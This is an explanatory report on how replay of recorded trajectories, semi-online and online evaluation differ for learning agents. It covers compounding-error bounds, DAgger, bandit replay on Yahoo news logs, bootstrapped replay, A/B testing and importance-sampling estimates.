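# Online and semi-online evaluation of learning agents compared with replay of recorded trajectories

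## What replay, semi-online and online evaluation each measure

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in several steps, observing the result of each action before taking the next. In replay evaluation, the agent is shown recordings of attempts by a person or another program, and its actions cannot change what comes next in the recording. In online evaluation, the agent acts in a simulated or real environment that responds to its actions. Semi-online evaluation uses recorded data, but part of what the agent sees depends on its own earlier outputs.

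The difference matters most for learning agents, whose later behaviour changes with the feedback they receive. Some learn by updating their weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Others keep their weights fixed and save information to a memory that they consult in later tasks. Recordings can show how either kind of agent learns from somebody else's experience, but not how it would learn from its own.

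### A travel booking and its record

Suppose a language-model assistant books travel. A user asks for a flight to Lisbon on Thursday. The assistant searches for fares and proposes the cheapest flight, which leaves at 6.40. The user replies that she never flies before nine. The assistant searches again, proposes a 10.15 departure and books it when she agrees.

The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of taking action a at step t given the history h of everything observed, done and rewarded up to that point. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of events in one whole attempt: the request, the searches, the fare lists, the bad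 proposal, the objection and the booking.

A policy does not fix a trajectory by itself, because the world has a part in it too. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook formula for the probability of a trajectory τ:

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here d₀ is the probability of the starting situation s₀ (this user, this request, Thursday's fares). The policy π gives the probability of each action, and T is the probability that the world then moves to the next situation. Because T depends on the action, a different policy changes which situations come up as well as which actions are taken. If the assistant had first asked about departure times, the record would contain neither the 6.40 proposal nor the complaint about it.

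That complaint is feedback. The formula leaves feedback out, but the record for a learning agent has to include it. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates verbal criticism from button presses such as "dislike" and from implicit signals such as closing the session. The traveller might have given only an implicit signal, by saying nothing and booking by telephone.

The Lisbon trajectory is on-policy data for the assistant that produced it. If the developers show the same file to a new version of the assistant, it is off-policy data for that version, meaning that a different policy produced it. The old version is then called the logging policy. Whether a recording is on-policy therefore depends on the agent it is used with. If an agent learns during the week, its recordings from Monday are, strictly speaking, off-policy by Friday, because its policy has changed.

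### Two uses of recordings

The more common use of recorded trajectories is to ask a fixed agent for the next action at every recorded step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for agents that operate phone apps. Each task comes with a reference trajectory that reached a valid end. At each step, the evaluator gives the model the recorded screenshot and a history rebuilt from the earlier recorded steps, and compares the action it proposes with the recorded one. The test then moves to the next recorded screen, whatever the model proposed. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the two actions match. The paper reports it in a lenient form, which requires only the right type of action (such as a click or a scroll), and in a strict form, which also requires the right target or text.

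In the Lisbon case, a new assistant might respond to the opening request by asking when the user likes to fly. The record has a fare search at that point, so the evaluator marks the question as a miss. The next step then includes the fare list as though the assistant had searched.

Replay evaluation does not have to score a new response by its agreement with the recorded one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take de-identified conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, keep the opening part fixed and have a new model write the next response. They want to know how often undesired behaviour appears in the new responses, which does not require treating the old model's reply as the correct answer.

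The other use of recordings is as experience for the agent to learn from. The evaluator gives a learning agent a hundred past bookings with the users' corrections, lets it update its memory or weights, and then tests it on trips it has not seen. MemoryBench does this with logs of simulated feedback. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) includes such a condition for assistants that remember personal details. Every assistant builds its memory from conversations that gpt-4.1 conducted, then answers questions about the user.

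Step-by-step questioning measures how well a policy decides in situations that the logging policy reached. Feeding recordings to a learner measures how much it learns from another agent's successes and mistakes. The learner's final test on new trips may be a replay or an online test. An agent could do well in both uses of recordings and still be poor at getting useful feedback for itself, for instance because it never asks the question that would reveal the nine o'clock rule.

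### The range of designs

The table below lists five ways to evaluate agents. The first row is replay evaluation, the next two are semi-online and the last two are online.

| Design | Who chooses the actions that move the session on? | Do observations respond to the agent? | Does feedback respond? | May the agent learn during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure replay | The logging policy; the tested agent only proposes | No | No | Only from recorded feedback on someone else's actions |
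| Replay with the agent's own history kept | The logging policy; the agent's proposals enter its history | The history does; screens and results do not | No | Only from its agreement with the recording |
| Recorded data with a simulated continuation | The recorded participants up to a cut, the tested agent after it | Yes, after the cut | Yes, from a simulated user | Yes, after the cut |
| Simulated environment or user | The tested agent | Yes, as far as the simulation reaches | Yes, simulated | Yes, if memory or weights carry over between tasks |
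| Live service | The tested agent | Yes | Yes, from real people | Yes, with consequences for those people |

An agent working on a real phone rereads its own past actions, and often its own past reasoning, before each step. In pure replay it rereads an expert's actions instead, usually without any reasoning. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the failure of replay-trained agents in real use to this mismatch. Semi-online evaluation removes the mismatch by keeping the agent's own history, but the screens still come from the recording, so it can test the agent only along the path the recorded person took.

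A simulated continuation starts from a recorded session but stops following it at some point. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses real sessions in which people worked with an agent on a deliverable. Each new run begins with the original opening message and files. A language model then plays the user, based on a profile. It reads what the tested agent produces and either gives feedback or stops, with a limit of 30 user turns. Every run gets a fresh agent and a separate workspace, so earlier runs don't affect the comparison, but agents also can't carry lessons from one session to the next.

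An evaluator using a fully simulated environment needs no recorded session. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for telephone agents, makes 100 isolated copies of an environment and fills each with one caller and matching customer and card records. The simulated caller has a goal, private knowledge, an accent and a speaking style. The agent has to talk to the caller and look up records, and a lookup can fail, return several cards or contradict what the caller said.

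Evaluators have less control over test conditions when agents run live. Li and colleagues cite WebVoyager, whose agents navigate real websites where constant updates and pop-up windows make the next page hard to predict. WebVoyager's tasks still come from a benchmark, whereas a live service has users who will be annoyed or lose money if they do not get what they want.

### Words with more than one meaning

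An evaluation is "online" if the agent interacts directly with an environment, whether or not an internet connection is involved. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), a software package for research on models that predict their surroundings, uses the word this way for simulated environments, and Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They count Terminal-Bench as online because its agents work in isolated command-line systems that execute their commands. They count Mind2Web as offline, although its pages come from real websites, because the agent sees cached snapshots and the evaluator compares its choices with a human's.

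"Experience replay" is a training technique, not an evaluation method. As Levine and colleagues describe, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) stores its past steps in a buffer, and the training procedure reuses them for later updates. Benchmark papers use "replay" in other senses. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), it covers rebuilding the benchmark from its source data and rescoring stored runs without running the model again. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* uses "replaying" for the regenerated responses that Williams and colleagues study. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* uses "replay" for its simulated continuations, which are semi-online as this report uses the term.

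*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses "replay agent" in a different sense, for a script that repeats recorded actions without looking at the screen. On OSWorld and MobileWorld, two well-known benchmarks with running software, the script beat the frontier model whose actions it copied. Its score fell to nearly zero when each test used a new combination of data, visual theme and starting state. An environment that always starts from the same state can therefore reward memorisation, even if it responds to every action.

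"Semi-online" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Lu and colleagues use it mainly for a way of training on recorded trajectories, and secondarily for a score that ends each attempt at the agent's first mismatch with the recording. After a mismatch, Qu and colleagues' score uses the recorded step and continues. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) is also a training method. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the word describes timing. One copy of a model generates practice answers, another learns from them, and the two synchronise only every s updates, so s = 1 is fully online. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (2023) uses the related term "semi-offline" for mixing the model's own words with recorded ones, where the share of the model's own words ranges from 0 (offline) to 1 (online). For any of these labels, a reader should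 check what the agent's output can change.

Driving and robotics researchers call replay evaluation "open-loop" and online evaluation "closed-loop". Li and colleagues instead mostly use "open-loop" for an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start and ignores what happens afterwards.

### What replay offers, and how it may mislead

Replay has strong practical advantages. Levine and colleagues point out that live interaction can be expensive in robotics and education and dangerous on the road or in a hospital, whereas an assistant under replay takes no real actions. Every system gets the same inputs, so scores don't depend on conditions that change from day to day, such as fares, and anyone can repeat the test next year. Coverage may be the biggest advantage. Lu and colleagues note that adding a new app to an online test means writing simulation or checking code, which can take more labour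 than collecting recordings by hand. AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, holds 15,283 demonstrations from 833 apps, while AndroidWorld, where agents act on a running system, has 116 tasks. Replay can also save time. Ai and colleagues found some memory systems so slow that on-policy runs over all their data would have taken days or weeks. The saving is not always large, however. Cheng and colleagues put the cost of their simulated user at $0.17 per test instance, against about $13 for running gpt-4.1 as the assistant under test.

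Replay may mislead because it tests an agent in situations it might never reach and omits those it would. According to Qu and colleagues, replay assumes that the agent stays on the recorded path and that a history made by someone else can stand in for its own. When either assumption fails, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the recorded data and those the agent would meet by acting. Step accuracy can be too low for an assistant that reaches Lisbon by a different and equally good route, and too high for one that would have gone wrong at the second step, since the recording puts it back on course before a mistake can lead to others. A learning agent has a further problem, because the recorded feedback is about another agent's mistakes. The new assistant can learn from it that this user never flies before nine. But if its own weakness is booking non-refundable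 fares without asking, the recording contains no complaint about that for it to learn from.

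## How an agent's own actions change what it sees and learns

Distribution shift starts when an agent takes an action that differs from the recorded one, and even an agent that rarely does this is likely to do it at least once in a long task. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 98%, so it departs from the recorded path on 2% of steps. If the departures are independent, its chance of staying on the path for n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 and 2% for 200.

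The 36% figure is correct only if departures at different steps are independent. With 98% step accuracy, an agent departs from the recorded path an average of once per 50-step task. If it departs exactly once in every task, it never completes the recorded path. If it departs at every step in 2% of tasks and never in the rest, it completes the path in 98% of tasks, with the same step accuracy.

### How far two policies can differ

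Leaving the path does not always change the result, and the coupling bound limits how much it can. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states the bound for language agents that search for evidence and then answer a question. Its training method returns to a saved point in an attempt and runs both the action the agent took and an alternative. A frozen copy of the agent then finishes both branches. The paper calls this replay, but this report counts it as semi-online because the search tools respond to each branch. The bound is needed because the agent keeps changing during training while the copy stays the same, so the two policies' scores can differ.

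Call the policies π and μ. The final score lies between 0 and 1, and at most L decisions remain. Assume that in every history either policy could reach, the total variation distance between their action probabilities is at most ε. This distance is the smallest possible chance that the two policies' actions differ when we draw them jointly.

Now imagine running the two policies side by side, with the same random events in the environment, and drawing their actions so that they agree as often as possible. As long as their histories match, they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore agree at all L steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴸ, in which case they produce the same trajectory and the same score. Otherwise their scores differ by at most 1. This gives

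|Q_π(h, a) − Q_μ(h, a)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ ≤ Lε

where Q(h, a) is the expected final score after taking action a at history h and continuing under the policy in the subscript. The last step holds because the chance that at least one of L events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

For ε = 0.1% and 50 steps, the two policies' expected scores differ by at most 0.049. For ε = 2%, the sharper form of the bound gives 0.64, and the simpler form, Lε, gives 1, which rules out no difference in score. The bound also requires a limit on errors that holds in every reachable situation. Replay does not establish this, because step accuracy is an average over recorded situations. The agent with exactly one wrong step per task has an average error rate of 2% but leaves the path in every task, which is more than the 64% the sharper form would allow, though still within Lε.

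### Why errors compound

When a task has only a final score between 0 and 1, leaving the path can lower that score by at most 1. If every step has its own cost, as when a car drifts out of its lane, the damage also depends on how long the agent stays off the path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn to copy an expert from demonstrations. Standard theory assumes that such a program sees the same distribution of inputs in testing as in training. They pointed out that a learned policy influences its own future inputs, and they derived a bound on its extra cost that grows with the square of the task's length.

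Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the rate at which a policy π disagrees with the expert π* in situations that the expert reaches. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over L steps. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + L²ε

One factor of L comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. The other comes from the steps after a mistake, when the policy may be in situations that its training data never covered and may incur the full cost at each of up to L remaining steps. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 2.5 units of extra cost, compared with 0.05 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened.

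The worst case can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) of a program that predicts a sequence one output at a time. It errs at rate ε when it receives the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output, the expected number of errors over L steps is

L/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴸ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of ε = 2% per step and L = 50 steps, the formula gives about 14.6 errors, compared with one if errors did not carry forward. The formula applies to a chain in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. A replay test would supply the correct previous output at every step, so it would measure 98% accuracy.

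### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects training data under the learner's own policy. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recordings. In each later round, the learner acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation. The expert may also take control for some steps in early rounds, because a poor early policy can waste time in situations that later versions won't meet.

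The guarantee depends on recoverability, which Ross and colleagues express as a constant u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uLε

We can see why by starting with a run in which the expert makes every decision and handing the steps over to the learner one at a time from the beginning. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, in which case it adds at most u. There are L handovers, so with 50 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 0.15.

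This result requires an expert who can label any situation the learner gets into. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as L, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger's guarantee also requires enough rounds (roughly in proportion to uL), a strongly convex training loss, and some policy that fits the accumulated data with few errors. The simplest form of the guarantee also assumes unlimited trajectories in each round.

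In the inequality with L²ε, ε is the agent's error rate in the expert's situations, which replay measures, while in the one with uLε it is the error rate in the agent's own situations, which an evaluator has to run the agent to measure. Even if an expert could easily recover from the agent's mistakes, a low error rate in replay doesn't guarantee good performance in live use, because there the agent has to recover by itself.

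In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a human played a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off. A program trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were very similar and didn't teach it to correct its own mistakes. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

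In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The agent trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle. More expert data didn't help, because the expert was never in that position.

DAgger's advantage was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% character accuracy, compared with 85.5% for DAgger. The gap was probably narrow because only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses. An agent that operates a phone or talks to a customer determines much more of what it sees next.

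### When imitation avoids the quadratic cost

Later work has shown that learning from recordings does not always carry a quadratic cost. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed behaviour cloning, which means training on an expert's recorded actions alone. Their version uses the logarithmic loss, the same loss that developers use to pre-train language models. For each recorded action, the penalty is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to that action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

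J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is expected total reward instead of cost, R is the range of the total reward, n is the number of recorded trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The task length L does not appear in the formula, but if each step can earn up to 1, then R = L and the loss grows linearly with L.

This holds under three conditions. The expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation. The learner's set of policies must include the expert's, a condition called realizability. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) does, so that log|Π| doesn't grow with L. With a separate policy for every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to L, the quadratic dependence on L returns, and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the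 number of demonstrations needed can grow quadratically even with shared parameters, and in the worst case online learning does no better.

Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor by counting trajectories instead of steps. Their proof uses the probability that the expert and the learner disagree at least once in a trajectory. For a deterministic expert, this probability is the same whichever of them produced the trajectory, because both are in the same situations until they first disagree.

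An evaluator can count the recordings on which an agent matches every action. If the logging policy is deterministic and the agent acts the same way on a recorded history as on its own, the share of such recordings estimates how often the agent would stay on the logging policy's path when run live. This estimate doesn't assume that errors at different steps are independent, so it can separate the agents that all had 98% step accuracy. It doesn't measure what happens after an agent leaves that path.

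Foster and colleagues' theorem concerns how much data a learner needs, so it does not make a given step accuracy more reassuring. They repeat that the older bound is tight for a policy with a given error rate, even in an environment with only three states. Their experiments met the realizability condition by design, since the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert. Under that condition, the imitator's shortfall did not grow significantly with task length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did grow in a language task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the expert being more complex for longer sequences.

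An agent trained to copy a person may have no available policy that matches the person exactly. This is called misspecification, and the resulting error can still be multiplied by the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that a learner could in principle avoid this amplification, but that computationally efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a point. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive training for this case, using extra offline data to reduce the number of expert demonstrations needed. The amplification can be worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly benign settings in which the error in deployment exceeds the error on expert data by a factor that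 grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Departures that do no harm

Replay counts every departure from a recorded trajectory as a mistake, even when the departure is harmless. Suppose two agents attempt 50-step tasks, and each agent's departures are independent across steps. The first departs on 2% of steps and never recovers, so it has 98% step accuracy and completes 36% of tasks. The second departs on 10% of steps, always to take an equally good route, and completes every task. Replay ranks the second agent lower because its step accuracy is only 90%. Scoring the agents by how many recordings they match in full widens the gap, because the first matches all 50 actions 36% of the time and the second only about 0.5%.

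How much harm a departure from the expert's action does depends on what follows it. Under Foster and colleagues' definition of recoverability, an action as good as the expert's does no harm. They also use a signed version of the measure because they do not assume that the expert is optimal, and an alternative can be better than the expert's action. A recording of only the expert's path contains neither measure.

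Meng and colleagues treat their main score as a lower bound because it requires an agent to cite the complete set of supporting evidence, and the annotated sets may omit valid chains of evidence. For individual decisions, they can run the alternative action and observe the result. They tested this on 2,000 decision points in a small environment where they could enumerate every possible future. A model that predicted the value of each action had a root-mean-square error of 0.116, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they ran some of the branches and used the results to correct the predictions, the error fell to 0.067. The method needs an exact copy of the tools' state at the decision point. Unless the evaluator has an isolated or emulated version, this is difficult to obtain for a live service and impossible for an irreversible action.

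### Actions decide which feedback arrives

A learning agent's actions determine both the situations it meets and the evidence it gets. Levine and colleagues put exploration outside the scope of learning from a fixed dataset. If the data contain no examples of high reward, the learner may have no way to discover them. They also say they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee success for any such learning method. Improving on the recorded behaviour requires answering "what if" questions about actions the data do not show.

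Suppose a travel assistant can search for fares on site A or site B. The logging policy sent all 1,000 recorded requests to site A, which finds a flight the user accepts on 60% of requests. The log would be the same whether site B succeeded on 80% of requests or 40%, so an agent can't learn from it how well site B works.

An online agent could try each site 20 times and then stay with the one that did better. Over 100 requests, always using site A gives 60 successes on average. The experimenting agent can expect about 75 if site B's success rate is 80%, and about 55 if it is 40%, allowing for the roughly one-in-ten chance that it picks the wrong site after so few trials. Whether the experiment is worthwhile therefore depends on site B's success rate, which the log does not contain. The log also doesn't show whether a particular agent would try site B at all. If the logging policy had sent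 some requests to B with known probabilities, an evaluator could use importance weighting to estimate B's success rate from those requests.

An agent that acts online can still miss useful information if it doesn't explore deliberately. Foster and colleagues construct an environment in which one state, never visited by the true expert, reveals which of two experts the learner should copy. A learner that visits this state on purpose finds the right policy after a few attempts. A learner that relies on recordings needs more of them as the task gets longer. DAgger, which learns online, also needs more data for longer tasks because it doesn't explore deliberately. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows the effect of exploration separately from that of interaction.

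Recorded feedback can also make the tested agent look unable to learn, because the feedback is about another agent's mistakes. Suppose the logging agent filed 100 expense claims and forgot the receipt on 30 of them, and staff corrected it each time. The tested agent always attaches the receipt but enters the wrong currency on 20% of claims. An evaluator trains it on the 100 recorded claims and their corrections, then tests it on new claims, and it still gets the currency wrong on 20% of them. The evaluator might conclude that the agent does not learn from feedback, but it has had no feedback on its own mistakes. If it had filed the claims itself, it would have received its first correction about currency after about five claims on average.

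Replay misrepresents what each agent would experience, even if both forget receipts. A fast learner acting for itself might stop forgetting after two corrections and then receive no more, while a slow learner would keep forgetting and keep being corrected. In replay, both receive the same 30 corrections from the log. A test afterwards may show which one learned more, but not how many faulty claims each would have filed along the way. AMemGym and experiments with passive learners measure how much it matters whether an agent learns from its own interactions.

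An agent's questions are hard to evaluate in replay for the same reason. An agent that is unsure of the currency can ask the traveller, which adds one message to the conversation. Whether asking helps depends on the traveller's answer and what the agent does with it, and the recording includes an answer only if the logging agent asked much the same question. An evaluator can judge whether the question was sensible, but not whether it would have prevented an error.

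Replay can test a small part of recovery if the logging agent made mistakes. The evaluator can show the tested agent the situation just after a mistake and check whether it proposes a reasonable correction. This tests only one step, and the mistake is the logging agent's. To measure recovery in full, the evaluator has to let the tested agent make its own mistake, see whether it notices, and follow what happens when it tries to correct it. Recordings of the Mario expert would not allow even the one-step test, because they don't show Mario pressed against an obstacle.

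## Estimating live performance from logged data

The log in which all 1,000 requests went to site A contained no information about site B. Suppose the developers had instead programmed the assistant to send each request to site B with probability 0.1 and to record that probability. About 100 requests would have gone to B, and they would be a fair sample because they were chosen at random. The developers could then use the log to estimate how well an assistant that always used B would perform live, without running it. The estimate would be unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs would equal the true value.

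The strongest case for recorded data is that it can be used to estimate live performance, a task researchers call off-policy evaluation. This case applies when the logging policy acted partly at random and the log includes the probabilities of its actions. Most recordings of people or agents at work meet neither condition.

### Replay that skips the mismatches

The simplest case is a task with a single decision. A news site knows a few things about a visitor (the context), shows one of K articles and sees whether the visitor clicks (the reward). Researchers call this a contextual bandit. The article shown to one visitor doesn't affect who arrives next, so the agent cannot diverge from a recorded trajectory and errors cannot compound. The remaining difficulty is that the log records each visitor's response only to the article the site displayed.

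Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed a replay method for this problem at Yahoo, building on a sketch in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). The logging policy chooses articles uniformly at random. The evaluator then goes through the log row by row:

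1. Show the learner the logged context and let it choose an article, using whatever it has learned so far.
2. If its choice differs from the logged one, skip the row. The learner sees no reward and does not update.
3. If the choices match, reveal the logged reward, add it to the learner's score and let the learner update.

Skipped rows don't count against the learner, as they would under step accuracy. The chance of a match is 1/K on every row, whichever article the learner picks and however the visitor would have responded. The matching rows therefore contain the same mix of visitors as live traffic, and all their feedback is about the learner's own choices, so they are in effect on-policy data drawn from an off-policy log. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that every possible history of matching rows is exactly as likely as it would be live.

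Replay discards much of the log. If the logged choices were made uniformly at random among ten options, only about 100,000 of a million rows are used. For a fixed policy with true average reward g, K options and a log of L rows, the error is on the order of √(Kg/L), so halving the error takes four times as many rows. Replay can also handle a logging policy that is random but not uniform, but it then skips more rows.

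A learner may have no such error bound. Li, Chu and colleagues give an example with two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody clicks. Visitors fall into two groups of equal size, and a badly designed learner shows the first article forever if its first visitor is from one group, or the second article forever if that visitor is from the other. Its expected click rate is 50%, but every run gives 100% or 0%, however long it lasts. A live test would be just as misleading, since it is also a single run. Offline, the evaluator can easily repeat the run on different samples of the log. The researchers did this 100 times for each of three ordinary bandit algorithms, using random halves of a log of over four million visits. The standard deviation was about 2.4% of the average click rate for one algorithm and below 1.5% for the other two.

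### The check against Yahoo's live traffic

For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors to Yahoo's front page saw articles chosen at random from a pool of about 20, which produced a log of about 40 million events. A second group saw whichever article a live system rated most clickable at the time. Li, Chu and colleagues replayed the live system's choices on the random log. The estimated click rates were very close to the actual ones, both for individual articles and for the whole policy on each day.

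A fair comparison required counting one visitor's consecutive views of the same article as a single view. The live group kept seeing the leading article, and people probably become less likely to click on a story each time they see it. So even on a news page, what a system shows can affect the feedback it gets later.

The researchers then tested three models that adapt to clicks. Business rules sometimes forced a particular article onto the page, and the logs did not record when, so offline and live click rates could not match directly. For each day and model, the researchers divided the offline rate by the live rate, then checked whether these ratios varied together across models. The regression slope was 1.019 for two simple models compared over 16 days, and 1.113 for a simple model and a personalised one compared over 18 days.

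They conclude that replay preserves the relative performance of the models. The second slope leaves some doubt, because if the regression line runs close to the origin, replay favoured one model over the other by about 11%, while the three algorithms in the repeated-run test differed by less than 10%. The live models also updated on clicks from the random group, so the comparison is a weaker check for a learner that must rely on feedback about its own choices.

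### A learner on a fast clock

Replay gives a learner a fair sample of visitors, but too few of them. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that a log of T rows gives the learner only about T/K opportunities to learn. Its score therefore measures performance after about T/K visitors, rather than the T the evaluator intended. This makes no difference for a fixed policy, but for a learner it is equivalent to making the world change K times too fast.

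News articles stay active for a few hours to two days. With 20 articles in the pool, a replayed learner gets as many visitors during an article's 24 hours on the site as a live learner would get in 72 minutes. A longer log does not help, because the extra rows are about other articles.

Replay favours algorithms that learn quickly over those that end up better, because it covers only the early part of their learning. Nicol and colleagues compare UCB, which learns how popular each article is overall, with LinUCB, which also learns which visitors like it. LinUCB has the better model but needs more data. In their simulation of 20,000 visitors and ten articles, replay would cover only the first 2,000 steps of each algorithm's learning. They think this bias is the most likely reason an algorithm resembling UCB won a public competition that used replay on Yahoo data.

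Their remedy is Bootstrapped Replay on Expanded Data (BRED). The evaluator draws K × T rows at random, with replacement, from the T logged ones and runs replay on this enlarged log. Replay keeps about T rows, so the learner has the right number of opportunities to learn. The evaluator repeats the procedure many times, takes the average as the estimate and uses the spread of the results to judge its possible error. Each original row appears about K times in an enlarged log, so BRED adds a little random noise to the visitor's features at each appearance to reduce the risk that the learner memorises the row.

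BRED gives up the guarantee of unbiasedness. Its proofs cover algorithms whose policy no longer changes, and Nicol and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible in general while an algorithm is still learning. In simulations where they knew the true click probabilities, BRED approached the correct value for LinUCB with much less data than replay. They could not run a live test on Yahoo's site, so they used replay on full segments of the log as the ground truth. When both methods estimated that value from a fraction 1/K of the rows, BRED came closer. Plain replay tended to underestimate it on small segments, because UCB had too little time to reach its normal click rate.

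BRED assumes that nothing changes within a segment, so the researchers cut the Yahoo log into about 630 segments, each with a fixed pool of articles. Longer segments would have averaged over real changes in the news, and shorter ones would have made the estimates less stable.

### Offline rankings and A/B tests

Online services usually settle such questions with an A/B test, in which they split live users at random between two systems and compare the results. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers generally regard online evaluation as the most realistic kind but that most academics have no access to it. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as a funnel, in which companies use offline estimates to eliminate most candidates and test only the rest live, because a live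 test can require millions of users and several weeks to detect a small effect.

The funnel works only if offline scores agree with live results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at the online shop OTTO. They used a single model to serve several groups of customers at once, with different offline scores for each group, to see which offline metrics went with better live results. They found significant alignments between offline metrics and live click rate, purchases after a click and units sold. A shop can repeat this procedure for its own metrics, which is safer than assuming that OTTO's results carry over.

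Researchers without live users need something else to check offline results against. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares rankings from ordinary logs, in which each user has reacted to few items, with rankings from much denser feedback. This comparison can expose errors caused by missing data. But both rankings come from recorded data, so their agreement would not show that a live test would produce the same ranking.

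*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than offline evaluation, even though its estimate for each algorithm is more accurate. In an A/B test, the two algorithms serve different users, so chance errors in their scores are independent. Offline estimates for both algorithms use the same log, so an unusually enthusiastic group of visitors tends to raise both scores, and much of the error cancels when the scores are compared.

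Suppose one algorithm's true click rate is a percentage point higher than the other's. In the A/B test, each estimate has a standard deviation of one point, so their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, and the worse algorithm gets the higher estimate about 24% of the time. If the offline estimates are twice as noisy but have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.89 points, and the worse algorithm gets the higher estimate about 13% of the time. These calculations assume normally distributed errors and unbiased estimates. A shared log would not remove a bias that favours one algorithm, such as the effect of the fast clock on slow learners. Konishi also proposes an estimator that introduces the same helpful correlation into A/B tests.

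### Importance sampling, models and doubly robust estimates

Skipping mismatches becomes impractical when a task has several steps. With ten choices at each step, a uniformly random log matches a given five-step sequence in one of every 100,000 sessions on average, so a million sessions would leave about ten matches.

Importance sampling reweights the sessions instead. Call the tested policy π and the logging policy μ. For n sessions with total rewards Rᵢ, the estimate is

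V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

The weight is the probability of the session under π divided by its probability under μ. The environment's responses contribute the same factors to both probabilities. These factors cancel, so the evaluator does not need to know how the environment works. The estimate is unbiased if the recorded probabilities are correct and μ has some chance of taking any action that π might take.

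In the travel log, a request that went to site B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 for an assistant that always uses B, and a request that went to A has a weight of zero. Suppose B succeeds on 70% of requests, but by chance 110 of the 1,000 requests went there, of which 77 succeeded. The estimate is 10 × 77/1,000 = 77%, which is too high because B got ten more requests than expected. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1,100, instead of by 1,000 gives 70%. This self-normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples but usually varies less. For a fixed, deterministic policy choosing among uniformly logged articles, it equals the average that the replay method computes.

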